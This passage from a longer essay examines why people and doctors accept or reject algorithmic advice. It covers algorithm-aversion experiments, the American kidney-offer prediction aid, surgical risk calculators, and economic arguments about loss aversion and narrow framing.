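Losses may matter more when the aid advises on whether to act at all. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people whether to grant loans, with an AI to advise them. Some also saw how much money the AI expected each option to make or lose. When the AI predicted a loss, participants who saw the figures followed 81% of its recommendations, compared with 71% among those who did not. When it predicted a profit, the figures made little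 difference. So people may readily accept a machine's numbers when those numbers favour caution. The evidence is weak, because this was a pilot study, the result had a p-value of 0.08, and a bad loan cost participants only a missed bonus of 4 cents.

### Doubting the stated rate

Perhaps some students didn't believe the program would succeed 70% of the time. That figure is based on past decisions, and a student might think a decision that a whole company depends on is unlike most of them.

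Doubt of this kind would explain why the stakes matter. Let V be how much a student cares about the company's success, and let c be her dislike of leaving decisions to a program, measured on the same scale. She chooses the program if

(program's success rate − consultant's success rate) × V > c

where the success rates are the ones she believes. If she accepts 70% and 60%, the left side is 0.10 × V. It grows with the stakes, so the program should gain supporters when the company is in danger, even among people who dislike programs. If she privately thinks that the program's rate is nearer 55%, the left side becomes −0.05 × V, and higher stakes drive her towards the consultant.

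The shift in the experiment therefore suggests that either some students doubted the numbers, or they disliked using a program more when the decision was grave. The second is quite possible, since a student may feel that a person should answer for a decision that could destroy a company, but not for a trivial one. Antoniou cites an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people hesitated to hand moral decisions to a machine.

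To separate the two, a researcher could pay students for accurately guessing how often each adviser succeeds in cases like the one described. Disbelief would explain the choice of the consultant's extra supporters if they all guessed below 60% for the program, but if they guessed 70% and still chose the consultant, they would be showing a preference for a human. In the experiment with six services, Filiz and colleagues decided payments by drawing from a pack of ten cards that the students could see, in which seven cards won for students who had chosen the algorithm and six for those who had chosen the humans. Students can hardly have doubted those odds, yet 39% chose the humans. They may have thought more about the imaginary patients and passengers than about the cards, or they may have been willing to give up 40 cents on average to have a human in charge.

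Antoniou built a formal model to tell beliefs from preferences. An evaluator judges work by a human or an algorithm, and her bias in favour of the human is

w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms − dislike of humans)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It shrinks as she learns more about the quality of a particular piece of work, because she then relies less on her general opinion of humans and machines. Her dislike doesn't shrink as she learns more. So if the bias fades as the work becomes easier to judge, it came from beliefs, and if it persists, it came from dislike.

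To test this, Antoniou recruited 349 people in the UK and paid them 50p each time they correctly judged whether an answer to an economic question was right. Some thought economists had written the answers, others thought chatbots had, and a control group wasn't told. One set of questions had clear mathematical answers, and the other called for judgment about policy. Antoniou wanted to see whether people marked down the chatbots more on questions of judgment, but they didn't mark them down significantly on either kind, so the experiment couldn't identify a source of aversion. She says belief and dislike might have cancelled each other out, but found no sign of that. She also kept the payment the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether stakes matter. Her method could help show this if someone applied it to a decision in which people do turn against the machine.

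A student might also have a milder doubt, accepting 70% as her best guess for the program but thinking that on a decision like this one the true figure could be anything from 45% to 95%. She might be surer of the consultant and put him between 55% and 65%. If she judges each adviser by the worst figure she considers possible, she will choose the consultant. This is ambiguity aversion. Researchers can test for it by giving her more evidence about the program's record in grave cases and seeing whether she changes her mind. Bizer and colleagues cite a study by Watson in which information about an algorithm's reliable past performance reduced aversion, while insight into how it worked did not.

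### Visible mistakes, lost control and blame

In the best-known study in this field, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who coined the term "algorithm aversion", found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make forecasts and sometimes get them wrong, even when they had seen it beat a human. In one of the two kinds of task, the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the algorithm's, according to the forensic-science review *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

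The students in Wolfsburg never saw either adviser at work, so visible mistakes can't explain their choices. A fair test would give one group the program's record as a number, 70 out of 100, and show another group the same 100 cases one at a time. If only the second group turned against the program, watching it fail would be the cause. But longer experience might make people trust the algorithm more. Bizer and colleagues cite an experiment on share-price forecasts in which aversion fell as people repeated the task with constant feedback and money at stake.

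Loss of control is another popular explanation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. But the student gives up the decision with either adviser, so a wish for control should count equally against both. A researcher could check this by adding a third option, in which students make the decision themselves and succeed, say, half the time. Students should choose this option if they want control, but stay with the consultant if they simply prefer humans to machines.

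Fear of blame explains the stakes result better, because a bigger disaster brings more blame. The instructions called the consultant "experienced and highly respected" and the program merely "specialized". A manager whose company collapsed could more easily defend hiring the consultant than buying the program. But the students had no boss or shareholders, so they would have had to imagine the blame. Fear of blame might also lead people to favour the machine, if they hope to pass responsibility on to it. This is one of Johnson's suggestions for why his participants deferred to the AI.

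An experiment can test for fear of blame by keeping the consequences the same and varying who finds out. If students who must publicly justify a failure choose the consultant more often than students whose choice stays secret, they fear blame. If secrecy makes no difference, their preference has another cause. Haduong and Smith mention a survey by Gazit and colleagues in which responsibility made managers worse at deciding when to rely on an AI, but the survey only recorded what the managers said they would do.

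### The attraction of a perfect forecast

An adviser's success rate counts every failure equally. Many decision aids instead forecast quantities, such as next quarter's sales, and their forecasts can be off by a little or a lot. How people feel about the size of an error affects whether they want to use an algorithm.

In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, 2020) found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. Each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between missing by 10 and missing by 12.

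Suppose an algorithm misses by 4 every time, while a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and misses by 9 the other half. The algorithm is better on average, since the human's average miss is 4.5. But a person whose annoyance equals the square root of the miss would prefer the human. The algorithm causes this person an annoyance of 2 every time, while the human causes 0 half the time and 3 the other half, which averages 1.5. Someone whose annoyance was proportional to the miss would prefer the algorithm, and someone who especially hated large misses would prefer it much more strongly. For example, if annoyance equals the square of the miss, the algorithm causes an annoyance of 16 and the human an average of 40.5.

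A person with diminishing sensitivity accepts worse average accuracy for a chance at a perfect prediction. This is risk seeking, as *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) notes. The algorithm is the safe option, and people pass it over because it is unlikely to be exceptionally accurate. This is roughly the opposite of the usual picture, in which cautious people avoid a risky machine.

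*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, published by Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, gives more detail on the 2020 experiments. In one, participants would pay more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being exactly right than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, participants chose between two models with equal average performance and preferred the one more likely to make a near-perfect forecast, even though it was also more likely to be far off.

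Dietvorst and Bharti also varied how predictable the outcome was. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the outcome became less predictable, the algorithm had less chance of a perfect forecast, and more people chose themselves. This held even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they believed that their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. Their choice seems to combine a preference for the best chance of an exact answer, which would be sensible in a contest that only rewards exact answers, with a belief that they are more likely to produce one than the best available algorithm. That belief may well be false, because unpredictability lowers people's chance of being exactly right as well as the algorithm's.

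In later work that includes 16 studies, Dietvorst argues that people who build predictive models often have a different aim from people who use them. He gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common and an average of 3.2. A standard model that minimises squared error would predict 3.2, a number that can never come up. His participants tended to predict the most likely outcome and to stick to outcomes that were possible. Someone who rejects a model that predicts 3.2 may have nothing against machines, and might be happy with one that predicts 5.

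*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports no sign of diminishing sensitivity in its survey data. This result and Dietvorst and Bharti's could both be right, because the survey concerned the number of errors people would accept from an algorithm, while Dietvorst and Bharti were interested in how far a forecast misses.

Another study, described by Chicago Booth, may bear more directly on stakes. After learning that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, people stuck with human forecasts even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They seem to have judged the algorithm against their goal when they should have compared it with the human forecasts. High stakes could easily raise the standard people expect an algorithm to meet. A 70% success rate may seem fine for a trivial decision but alarming when a company's survival depends on it, even if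 the alternative succeeds only 60% of the time. If this explains the students' choices, the effect of the stakes should disappear when the program succeeds 98% of the time and the consultant 88%, because the program would then meet almost anyone's standard. There is no particular reason to expect that if the cause is disbelief, dislike of machines or fear of blame.

Diminishing sensitivity can't explain the consultant's popularity. The advice either succeeds or fails, so it can't be nearly right, and a person who cares only about being right should choose the program because it is more likely to succeed. Dietvorst and Bharti also varied how predictable outcomes were, rather than the stakes. High stakes and unpredictability often occur together in medicine and investment, where people may reject even the best possible algorithm, but the outcome of a high-stakes decision can also be quite predictable.

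### How much of this is risk aversion?

Risk aversion probably explains none of the students' shift towards the consultant, because neither adviser was a safe option. To detect risk aversion, a researcher would have to offer a safe option, such as turning down both advisers and taking 60 cents for certain. A student who prefers this to the program's 70% chance of €1 gives up 10 cents on average for certainty, which is an ordinary risk-averse choice. A student who chooses the consultant gives up the same 10 cents on average and still has a 40% chance of getting nothing.

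Outside the laboratory, people who depart from a decision aid's recommendation often have a safe option like the 60 cents, since they can decline to operate, lend or invest. Risk aversion may well explain some of those refusals, and the lending pilot by Jakubik and colleagues provides very weak evidence that it does. But the experiments on algorithm aversion are poor evidence for this explanation. People who choose a worse human adviser over a better machine for the same prize more likely doubt the machine's record, want a person to be responsible or expect a standard of performance that neither adviser can meet. Those who choose an erratic human forecaster in the hope of a perfect answer are taking more risk than they would by relying on the machine.

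## What do doctors do when they are shown the predicted odds?

A doctor who is offered a kidney for a patient can accept it or wait for a better one. The offer often comes at night, with limited information about the donor. Waiting is also a gamble, even if it looks like the safe option, because the patient may die before a better kidney arrives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting gives the patient an 85% chance of being alive with a working kidney in three years, and waiting gives her 70%. If that is all she wants, she should accept however risk-averse she is, for the same reason that the students should have chosen the program with the better success rate. Real offers are harder, because a better kidney may last longer, and a patient might sensibly risk a wait for those extra years. (Most patients in choice experiments preferred a lower-quality kidney to a longer wait, according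 to *Kidney Transplant Wait Times Under Waiting List Expansion Scenarios*.)

*Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes*, a study of American transplant candidates, found that doctors declined 84% of kidneys from deceased donors for at least one candidate before accepting them for another. Candidates who died on the waiting list had received a median of 16 offers, compared with 17 for those who got a transplant from a deceased donor. About ten people a day died on the list after receiving at least one offer. The declined kidneys might not have saved them, since the people who died were older and more often had diabetes or vascular disease.

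### Why a failed graft weighs more than a death on the waiting list

In *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, Sharif (2022), a kidney specialist in Birmingham, argues that many transplant doctors are too cautious, partly because everyone can see whose decision it was when a transplanted kidney fails, while a death on the waiting list is hard to trace to a refusal months earlier. He quotes a remark that when a patient dies waiting, "we can blame the indifference of the Universe". He also points out that hospitals usually investigate early deaths after a transplant rigorously but have ignored the far more numerous deaths on the waiting list.

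In the invented example, 15 patients in 100 do badly after accepting and 30 in 100 do badly after waiting. A doctor who believes these odds will still decline if he gives a bad outcome on the waiting list less than half the weight of a bad outcome after surgery. Declining is the riskier choice for the patient because it doubles the chance of a bad outcome.

The American transplant network used to judge transplant programmes only by how many patients and grafts survived the first year after transplantation. A death on the waiting list did not hurt a programme's record, so doctors had an incentive to decline organ offers, much as football coaches have an incentive to punt. In December 2021 the network approved new measures that also cover deaths before transplantation and the share of offers a programme accepts.

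Nobody knows how common this sort of caution is. Sharif thinks it is widespread, but he concedes that objective data are lacking and infers it largely from differences between hospitals. He cites a study of American heart transplants in which programmes accepted between 12% and 62% of the hearts offered to their highest-priority patients, after adjustment for donors, patients and geography. Each 10% increase in a programme's acceptance rate was associated with 27% lower mortality on its waiting list, and patients did no worse in the five years after a transplant. This evidence is suggestive, but hospitals that accept more hearts may also have more staff or better surgeons.

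Some refusals seem to reflect chance more than caution. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit that ran the American transplant network under a federal contract, sent 57 kidney surgeons and nephrologists ten simulated offers a week for two weeks. Two of the offers in the second week were repeats with the names changed. UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices* reports that about 20% of the doctors changed their answer on each repeat, with no consistent shift towards accepting or refusing. A stable dislike of risk can't explain these changes, because the offers were the same both times.

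### An aid that predicts the cost of waiting

UNOS and the consulting firm Accenture built a decision aid for kidney offers. Since January 2023, doctors at every American programme that transplants kidneys into adults have been able to use it on DonorNet Mobile, part of the system through which hospitals answer offers. It gives them two predictions:

- how long the patient will wait for the next offer of a good kidney
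- how likely the patient is to die before that offer comes.

Doctors choose whether a good kidney means one scoring below 50 or below 30 on the kidney donor profile index (KDPI), where lower scores indicate better expected quality. According to UNOS's *Coming soon*, the display then gives the times within which 50% and 90% of similar patients would get an offer of such a kidney. That prediction depends on the patient's blood type, region, immune sensitivity, time on dialysis and place in the queue for the current kidney. A graph shows the patient's predicted survival over the next three years without a transplant, based on factors such as age, time on dialysis and diabetes.

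Both numbers help a doctor estimate the value of declining, a term in the break-even formula that she would otherwise have to guess. Neither is a predicted probability that the transplant will succeed. The aid also doesn't recommend an answer, so a doctor who sees a long wait and still declines isn't, strictly speaking, departing from a recommendation.

The predictions can give doctors a reason to wait as well as a reason to accept. Glyn Morgan, a transplant surgeon in Connecticut, uses them to judge whether to hold out for a better match. At Scripps Green Hospital in California, a team hesitated over a kidney from across the country for a patient with a high-risk medical history, but accepted it partly because the next offer seemed likely to be a long time coming. Both examples come from UNOS's *Predicting the future to help patients today*, which promotes the aid, so they show that it can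 affect decisions but not how often it does.

### From simulated offers to real ones

Before the launch, *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics* (McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) showed 53 transplant professionals kidney offers with varying predictions. Participants who saw the predicted time to a better offer and the patient's risk of dying agreed with one another more and felt more confident. A graph of the patient's chances of survival after accepting and after declining the offer sped up decisions but didn't change them. Stating the risk of death instead of the chance of survival also increased agreement and confidence.

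People can agree confidently on the wrong answer, so these results don't show that decisions got better. The developers went further in slides for the webinar *Transplant Decision Making Tools* (The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance, 2023), claiming that the predicted wait and the survival graph reduced errors. Yet McCulloh and colleagues report that the graph had no effect on the decision. About half the participants were coordinators or administrators rather than doctors, according to the slides. McCulloh was also chief data scientist at the Accenture division that helped build the aid, so an independent experiment would be welcome.

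In 2022, 15 kidney programmes tried the aid on real offers. Their acceptance rate on offers viewed through DonorNet Mobile rose from 16.8% to 19.7%, according to UNOS's *Predictive analytics*.

The rise might have happened anyway, particularly as the network had just approved measures that would count acceptance rates in a programme's assessment. The pilot could test this because it had a control group of 15 programmes, which answered their offers without the predictions. OPTN's *Predictive Analytics in DonorNet*, a set of slides from the national network, describes how the organisers paired each pilot programme with a control programme that had a similar location, number of transplants and racial mix of patients on its waiting list.

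UNOS says a risk-adjusted study of the two groups found that the aid was helping to increase acceptance, but it doesn't name the study or say how large the difference was. If acceptance at the control programmes also rose by three percentage points, the aid made no difference to acceptance. Before the national launch, UNOS had reported "no unintended effects on acceptance rates" during the pilot. The two statements may be compatible, since the aid was meant to raise acceptance, but the earlier one would be an odd way to report that it had. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that predictions make doctors accept more kidneys.

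Even a proven rise in acceptance wouldn't show that patients benefited. An accepted kidney may fail, and a patient who waits may get a better one. Often, a kidney that one hospital accepts would have gone to a patient further down the list, so more people get transplants only if hospitals accept kidneys that would otherwise have gone unused. To find out whether the aid helps, researchers would have to compare survival and time on dialysis at programmes with and without it, including patients who never get a transplant.

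### When declining is the better choice

Another aid compares accepting an offer with declining it more directly. In *A kidney offer acceptance decision tool*, Wey, Salkowski and colleagues (2018) predicted a patient's chances of being alive, and of having a working kidney, three years after either choice. They tested the tool on 5,000 randomly selected offers that doctors had declined.

The predictions of what followed a refusal were well calibrated, with an error below 3%, but their discrimination was modest, with an area under the curve of 0.69 for both outcomes. For survival, this means that in 69% of pairs made up of one patient who survived and one who died, the aid gave the survivor better odds, compared with 50% for guessing. An aid like this may be good enough for setting a hospital's general policy but still miss a lot about a particular patient.

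Accepting the kidney usually gave the patient better predicted chances. The advantage shrank or disappeared for kidneys with a high KDPI, for patients with high priority and in areas with many donors. A patient near the top of the list in such an area can turn down a poor kidney and expect another offer soon, so a doctor who declines it may be judging the odds correctly. But a blanket rule against kidneys above a certain KDPI was associated with worse outcomes, especially for high-priority patients, probably because they get the most offers.

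The prediction for accepting those 5,000 offers is harder to check, because doctors declined them. Wey and colleagues had to estimate it from kidneys that doctors did transplant. If the declined kidneys had faults that the data didn't record, they would have done worse than the aid predicted.

Doctors do consider things that the usual scores leave out, as the editorial *The Art and Science of Kidney Transplant Offer Evaluation* explains. A kidney with several blood vessels is a poor choice for a patient with badly calcified arteries, and a child's kidney may not suit an adult with a high body mass index. The editorial adds that KDPI predicts outcomes only moderately well, with a c-statistic (area under the curve) of 0.60. A surgeon who declines a kidney with a good score may therefore know something important that the score omits, as with Professor Glotz's broken leg. But this can't be true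 of all the doctors who changed their answers to identical offers.

Newer aids are designed to describe the alternative in more detail. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* presents one that simulates how long the patient would wait for the next kidney, and that kidney's quality and tissue match. Such forecasts depend partly on how many kidneys other doctors decline, so they would become less accurate if everyone began to act on them.

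### Surgeons who changed their estimates but not their minds

The best evidence on how doctors respond to predicted odds comes from surgery. In the 2016 trial *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks and colleagues gave 779 American surgeons four written cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. The surgeons estimated the chance that an operation would cause serious complications or death, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend it. A randomly chosen 395 also saw the figure from a risk calculator, which uses a patient's details to estimate the chance of complications or death.

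| Case | Average estimate without the calculator | Average estimate with the calculator | Calculator's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked blood supply to the gut | 64.6% | 43.7% | 25% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 53.4% | 47.7% | 38% |
| Blocked small bowel | 17.5% | 13.6% | 14% |
| Appendicitis | 24.4% | 13.4% | 5% |

Surgeons without the calculator estimated a higher risk than it did in every case. Those who saw its figure moved about halfway towards it for appendicitis and the blocked blood supply, and all the way for the blocked bowel. Their estimates also varied less. But their average readiness to recommend an operation was 3.7 out of 5, the same as in the group without the calculator.

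This is surprising, because surgeons who estimate a higher risk are usually less likely to operate. Sacks, Dawes and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate*, gave 767 surgeons cases of the same four conditions. Surgeons whose estimate of operative risk was one standard deviation above average were about 30 percentage points less likely to operate than those one standard deviation below. In the trial, the calculator lowered estimates by about half a standard deviation on average. If lower estimates make surgeons more likely to operate, this drop should have raised the share recommending surgery by roughly 7 percentage points.

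One explanation is that surgeons may sometimes decide to operate first and then judge the risk to be lower because of that decision, so correcting their estimate wouldn't change it. Another is that the calculator covered only the risk of operating. Sacks and colleagues found that surgeons also respond to the risk of not operating, and to the chance of recovery with and without surgery. A surgeon who thinks a patient will almost certainly die without an operation could sensibly recommend it whether the risk of serious complications is 65% or 44%.

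Emergency surgeons say much the same about their own work. Rosen, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators*, interviewed 20 of them in one American hospital system. One said of an operation he already knew was dangerous, "if the risk calculator spit out 30%, what am I gonna do different?" His question is fair, because a number that couldn't change the decision isn't worth much, especially to a surgeon with little time. Others complained that calculators leave out important facts about a patient, or that a rate for a population doesn't apply to an individual, which is Allport's old objection.

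Some of the surgeons made up their own minds first, then used calculators to persuade patients. They could show a reluctant patient that surgery was safer than he feared, or show a family that it was hopeless. The predicted odds may have the most influence when used this way. *The value of the "Surgical Risk Preoperative Assessment System" (SURPAS)*, a pilot study of real consultations about planned operations, found that 15.7% of patients said seeing their personal risks had affected their decision about surgery, compared with 1.5% of the people treating them. Both figures are self-reported, and doctors may not like to admit that a computer changed their minds.

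### The gist of a risk

The psychologist Valerie Reyna has a more general explanation for why precise numbers have so little effect. In her fuzzy-trace theory, people decide mainly by the gist of information, its bottom-line meaning, and rely less on exact details. Reyna (2008), in *A Theory of Medical Decision Making and Health*, applies the theory to surgical risk, among other subjects. A surgeon might remember both 65% and 44% as "very dangerous, but she needs it". The calculator would then improve the estimate he reports without changing the gist on which he bases his decision.

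*Visual and numeric risk information reduces variation in surgeon risk perception* (2023) describes an experiment in which 333 urologists were given six cancer cases with a visual display of the risks, the same kind of information as numbers, or neither. Both formats reduced the variation in surgeons' estimates of risk, but the share who favoured surgery didn't differ significantly between the groups. That share ranged from 19% to 69% depending on the case.

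In some cases, the information did affect whether the urologists would order heart or lung checks before the operation, according to *The effect of visual and numeric risk information on surgeon behavior*. So surgeons may use predicted risks to prepare for an operation that they have already chosen. Ray Tan, who presented the experiment, similarly suggested that current aids reinforce a surgeon's existing decision more than they guide it, UroToday reports. The researchers' follow-up paper, *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, examines how the same kinds of information affect surgeons' general impressions of surgery and its alternatives.

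In *Use and Usefulness of Risk Prediction Tools in Urologic Surgery*, a survey of 2,081 urologists, 30% routinely used risk prediction tools and 47% generally trusted their own assessment more than the tools. Experienced surgeons used the tools less. In 25 follow-up interviews, participants said they relied on intuition and rough approximations.

Their confidence is only partly justified. Sharif cites a review of 27 studies in which surgeons consistently overestimated how many patients would die within 30 days. Risk scores discriminated better than the surgeons in six of the seven studies that compared them. But surgeons predicted complications in general at least as well as the models did, so a urologist who trusts his own judgment about those isn't obviously wrong.

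Gist is only one possible explanation when a surgeon reports a lower risk but recommends the same operation. He may be thinking in rough categories, or he may have compared the exact figure with his break-even probability and found that it made no difference. To tell which, researchers would need to know each surgeon's break-even probability and show him figures on either side of it. A surgeon who made the same decision on both sides would be ignoring the number, even if he said otherwise.

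### Can information alone change a cautious decision?

A trial on pancreatic cysts came close to that test. Some of these cysts turn into cancer, so doctors keep scanning them as a precaution, and a calculator can identify patients whose risk is low enough to stop. *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception* (2026) gave 72 clinicians three written cases of low-risk cysts, and 37 of them also saw a calculator's prediction. Seeing the prediction had no significant effect on clinicians' risk estimates or on whether they would continue scanning. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

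The researchers also asked the clinicians how high the cancer risk would have to be to change their recommendation. The typical answer was 8% or 9%, but in the first case, a quarter of the clinicians gave a threshold of 2% or less and another quarter gave 13% or more. At a predicted risk of 5%, the first group would have reason to continue scanning and the second would have reason to stop, even if both accepted the calculator's number.

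Information is more likely to change a decision when it's about something the doctor doesn't think she already knows. Surgeons regularly see the results of operations and have firm opinions about the risks. Kidney doctors have much less experience of what would have happened if they had accepted an offer they declined, or of how long a particular patient will wait for the next one. This is a reason to expect the American kidney aid to change more decisions than a surgical calculator does, although the pilot hasn't yet shown this.

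All the surgical trials used written cases, in which nobody could die or be blamed. A planned study at the University of North Carolina would observe up to 20 urologists during real visits before and after they get a visual risk display, according to UNC Lineberger Comprehensive Cancer Center's *Designing Visual Tools to Enhance Cancer Surgeon Decision-making*. The study has no separate control group, so it may be hard to tell the effect of the display from other changes over time.

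Fear of blame may be harder to change than a mistaken estimate. A doctor who declines a kidney because a failed graft would count against him may already know that waiting is dangerous. Seeing a predicted 20% chance of death on the waiting list could still affect him, by making that death easier to imagine or harder to excuse afterwards. But changing how his programme is judged would address his motive directly. The American network tried both at nearly the same time. It released the kidney aid in January 2023 and, according to UNOS's *Nation’s transplant system acts to maximize organ use* (2023), planned to start counting acceptance rates when it assessed programmes that July. It also began a campaign to raise acceptance at a third of the country's transplant hospitals. Kidney transplants then rose by 6% at the programmes in the campaign and by 4% elsewhere, according to OPTN, but we can't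 tell from those figures how much of the increase, if any, came from giving doctors the odds.

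## When is caution a mistake rather than a preference?

The man who counts losses double made no error when he turned down an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60. But people make many decisions, and refusals that each look reasonable can add up to a result the person would reject. Some economists have concluded that a lot of ordinary caution is a mistake.

### What small refusals imply

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that even mild caution about small bets leads to absurd caution about large ones, if the person ranks options by expected utility. In that theory, people are cautious because each extra unit of wealth matters less to them than the one before.

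The running example shows how the proof works. Suppose a woman turns down the even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, and would turn it down however rich or poor she was. Let the last 60 units of wealth she owns be worth 1 each to her, on average. She refuses the gamble, so the next 100 units must be worth no more than 60 in total. She would also refuse if she were 100 richer, so the 100 units after those are worth at most 60% as much, or 36. The next 100 are worth at most 21.6, and so on. However much she wins, her winnings can't be worth more to her than

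60 + 36 + 21.6 + … = 60 / (1 − 0.6) = 150

Losing 150 units is at least 150 times as bad for her as losing one, since each further unit she loses matters at least as much as the one before. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 150 or winning a billion, which is ridiculous.

In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma cites a similar example from Rabin and Richard Thaler. Someone who always refuses a 50-50 chance of winning $11 or losing $10 must also refuse every 50-50 bet that risks $100, however large the prize.

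The theorem is a problem for people who would always refuse the same small bet, however wealthy they were. The woman in the first section, who owned only 70, also refused the gamble, but she would have accepted it if she had owned 1,000. Her caution fades as she gets richer, so it has no absurd consequences.

Most such people aren't absurdly cautious about large bets, so their refusals of small ones need another explanation. Replacing expected utility with another theory doesn't automatically provide one, because Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general alternatives. Loss aversion explains the refusals better. The man who counts losses double will accept an even chance of losing 150 or winning any amount above 300. He avoids the absurd conclusion because he measures gains and losses from his current position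 and ignores his total wealth. But this makes his choices depend on how many gambles he considers at once.

### A hundred actions together

Narrow framing means treating each decision as if it were the only one. Suppose the man will face the same choice several times, the outcomes are independent, and the true chance of success is 50% each time. If he takes two gambles together, he has a 25% chance of gaining 200, a 50% chance of gaining 40 and a 25% chance of losing 120. Counting the loss double, the pair is worth 50 + 20 − 60 = 10 to him, while a single gamble was worth −10. He should therefore accept the pair even though he should refuse a single gamble, and his dislike of losses is the same in both cases.

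| Number of actions | Average total | Chance of an overall loss | Value to the man who counts an overall loss double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | −10 |
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 19% | 69 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 1,998 |

With 100 actions, he comes out behind only if 37 or fewer succeed. In about 96% of such series, he gains between 400 and 3,600. If he considers the actions one at a time, he declines them all, giving up an average gain of 2,000 to avoid a 0.6% chance of an overall loss. This is the best argument for treating his caution as a mistake, because it holds even if his attitude to losses stays the same.

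The argument assumes that he cares about the total. Suppose instead that each failure hurts as it happens, and that successes before or after don't ease the pain. Then 100 actions bring 50 painful failures, and the series is worth 100 × −10 = −1,000 to him, so declining would make sense. This would be a strange way to count outcomes for a company's profits, but it's less strange for a surgeon who remembers every patient who died.

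The 0.6% figure also depends on the failures being independent. If the aid makes an error that affects all its predictions, many of the 100 actions could fail together.

### Samuelson's objection

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people who refuse one bet but accept a hundred like it are committing a fallacy. He had offered some lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take 100 such bets. Together, the 100 bets would win him $5,000 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall.

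Samuelson's proof that his colleague was inconsistent starts with the last bet. Whatever happened in the first 99, the colleague would rather not take the 100th, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99. Repeating this step for each earlier bet leads to the conclusion that he should take none.

This assumes that the colleague ranks options by the expected utility of his total wealth. It also assumes that he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, which Thoma calculates as ranging from $9,900 below his current wealth to $19,800 above it. Samuelson admitted in a footnote that the result could fail without this second assumption. If single bets become acceptable at higher incomes, and losses at lower incomes aren't infinitely bad, a long series may be worth taking. Ross later argued in *Adding Risks* (1999)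 that accepting a series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and is quite usual.

Even where Samuelson's assumptions hold, his proof shows only that refusing each single bet conflicts with accepting the series, not which choice the colleague should change. Samuelson took the refusals as given and rejected the series. Rabin's theorem is a good reason to do the opposite. A woman who refuses the running example at every level of wealth finds the series of 100 unattractive only because a gain of 10,000 is worth less to her than 150 units were before she won anything. Almost nobody has such preferences, so the refusals look like the mistake.

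Samuelson was right, though, that being nearly certain to come out ahead isn't a sufficient reason to gamble, because the size of an unlikely loss still matters. He points out that few people would take a 51% chance of winning a million dollars with a 49% chance of losing a million. The loss would be terrible for them, even though a win is more likely.

He also thought his colleague had asked for the wrong thing. A hundred full-size bets put $10,000 at risk, compared with $100 for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. In the running example, 100 independent actions that each gain 1 or lose 0.6 have the same average payoff and the same worst loss, 60, as one full-size action, but the chance of losing anything falls from 50% to 0.6%. Anyone who follows expected utility theory will accept favourable bets if they are small enough, because a tiny change in wealth hardly affects how much they value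 the next unit of wealth. An insurance company gets this benefit when it spreads its ships among more owners. If it only insures more ships, it increases the most it could lose.

### Correcting a person's answers

A decision analyst may try to remove loss aversion from someone's answers and then recommend what the person would choose without it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed a way to do this.

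Analysts often need to know how much a person values an outcome, such as living with a bad hip. In the probability equivalence method, the person states what chance of success would make a gamble as good as that outcome. In the certainty equivalence method, the gamble is fixed and the person names a sure outcome that would be as good. If people followed expected utility theory, both methods would give the same values, but the results differ systematically.

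Bleichrodt and colleagues blamed the disagreement between the two methods on loss aversion and probability weighting, two habits described by prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose under risk. Probability weighting means giving a probability more or less influence than its size deserves. People typically overweight small chances and underweight large ones. The researchers used existing estimates of both habits to adjust people's answers, which removed the disagreement in their experiment.

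Here is a simplified example that leaves out probability weighting. A patient can have an operation that will either restore her to full health or kill her. She says she would accept it only if the chance of success were at least 90%. Give full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Taken at face value, her answer means that her present health is worth 0.9. But suppose she sees full health as a gain and death as a loss, and counts the loss double. If u is the value of her present health, her answer then means that

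0.9 × (1 − u) = 2 × 0.1 × u

which gives u ≈ 0.82. An analyst who regards the doubling as a bias will recommend the operation whenever the chance of success is above 82%. If an aid predicts 85%, the patient's own answer is to refuse and her corrected answer is to accept.

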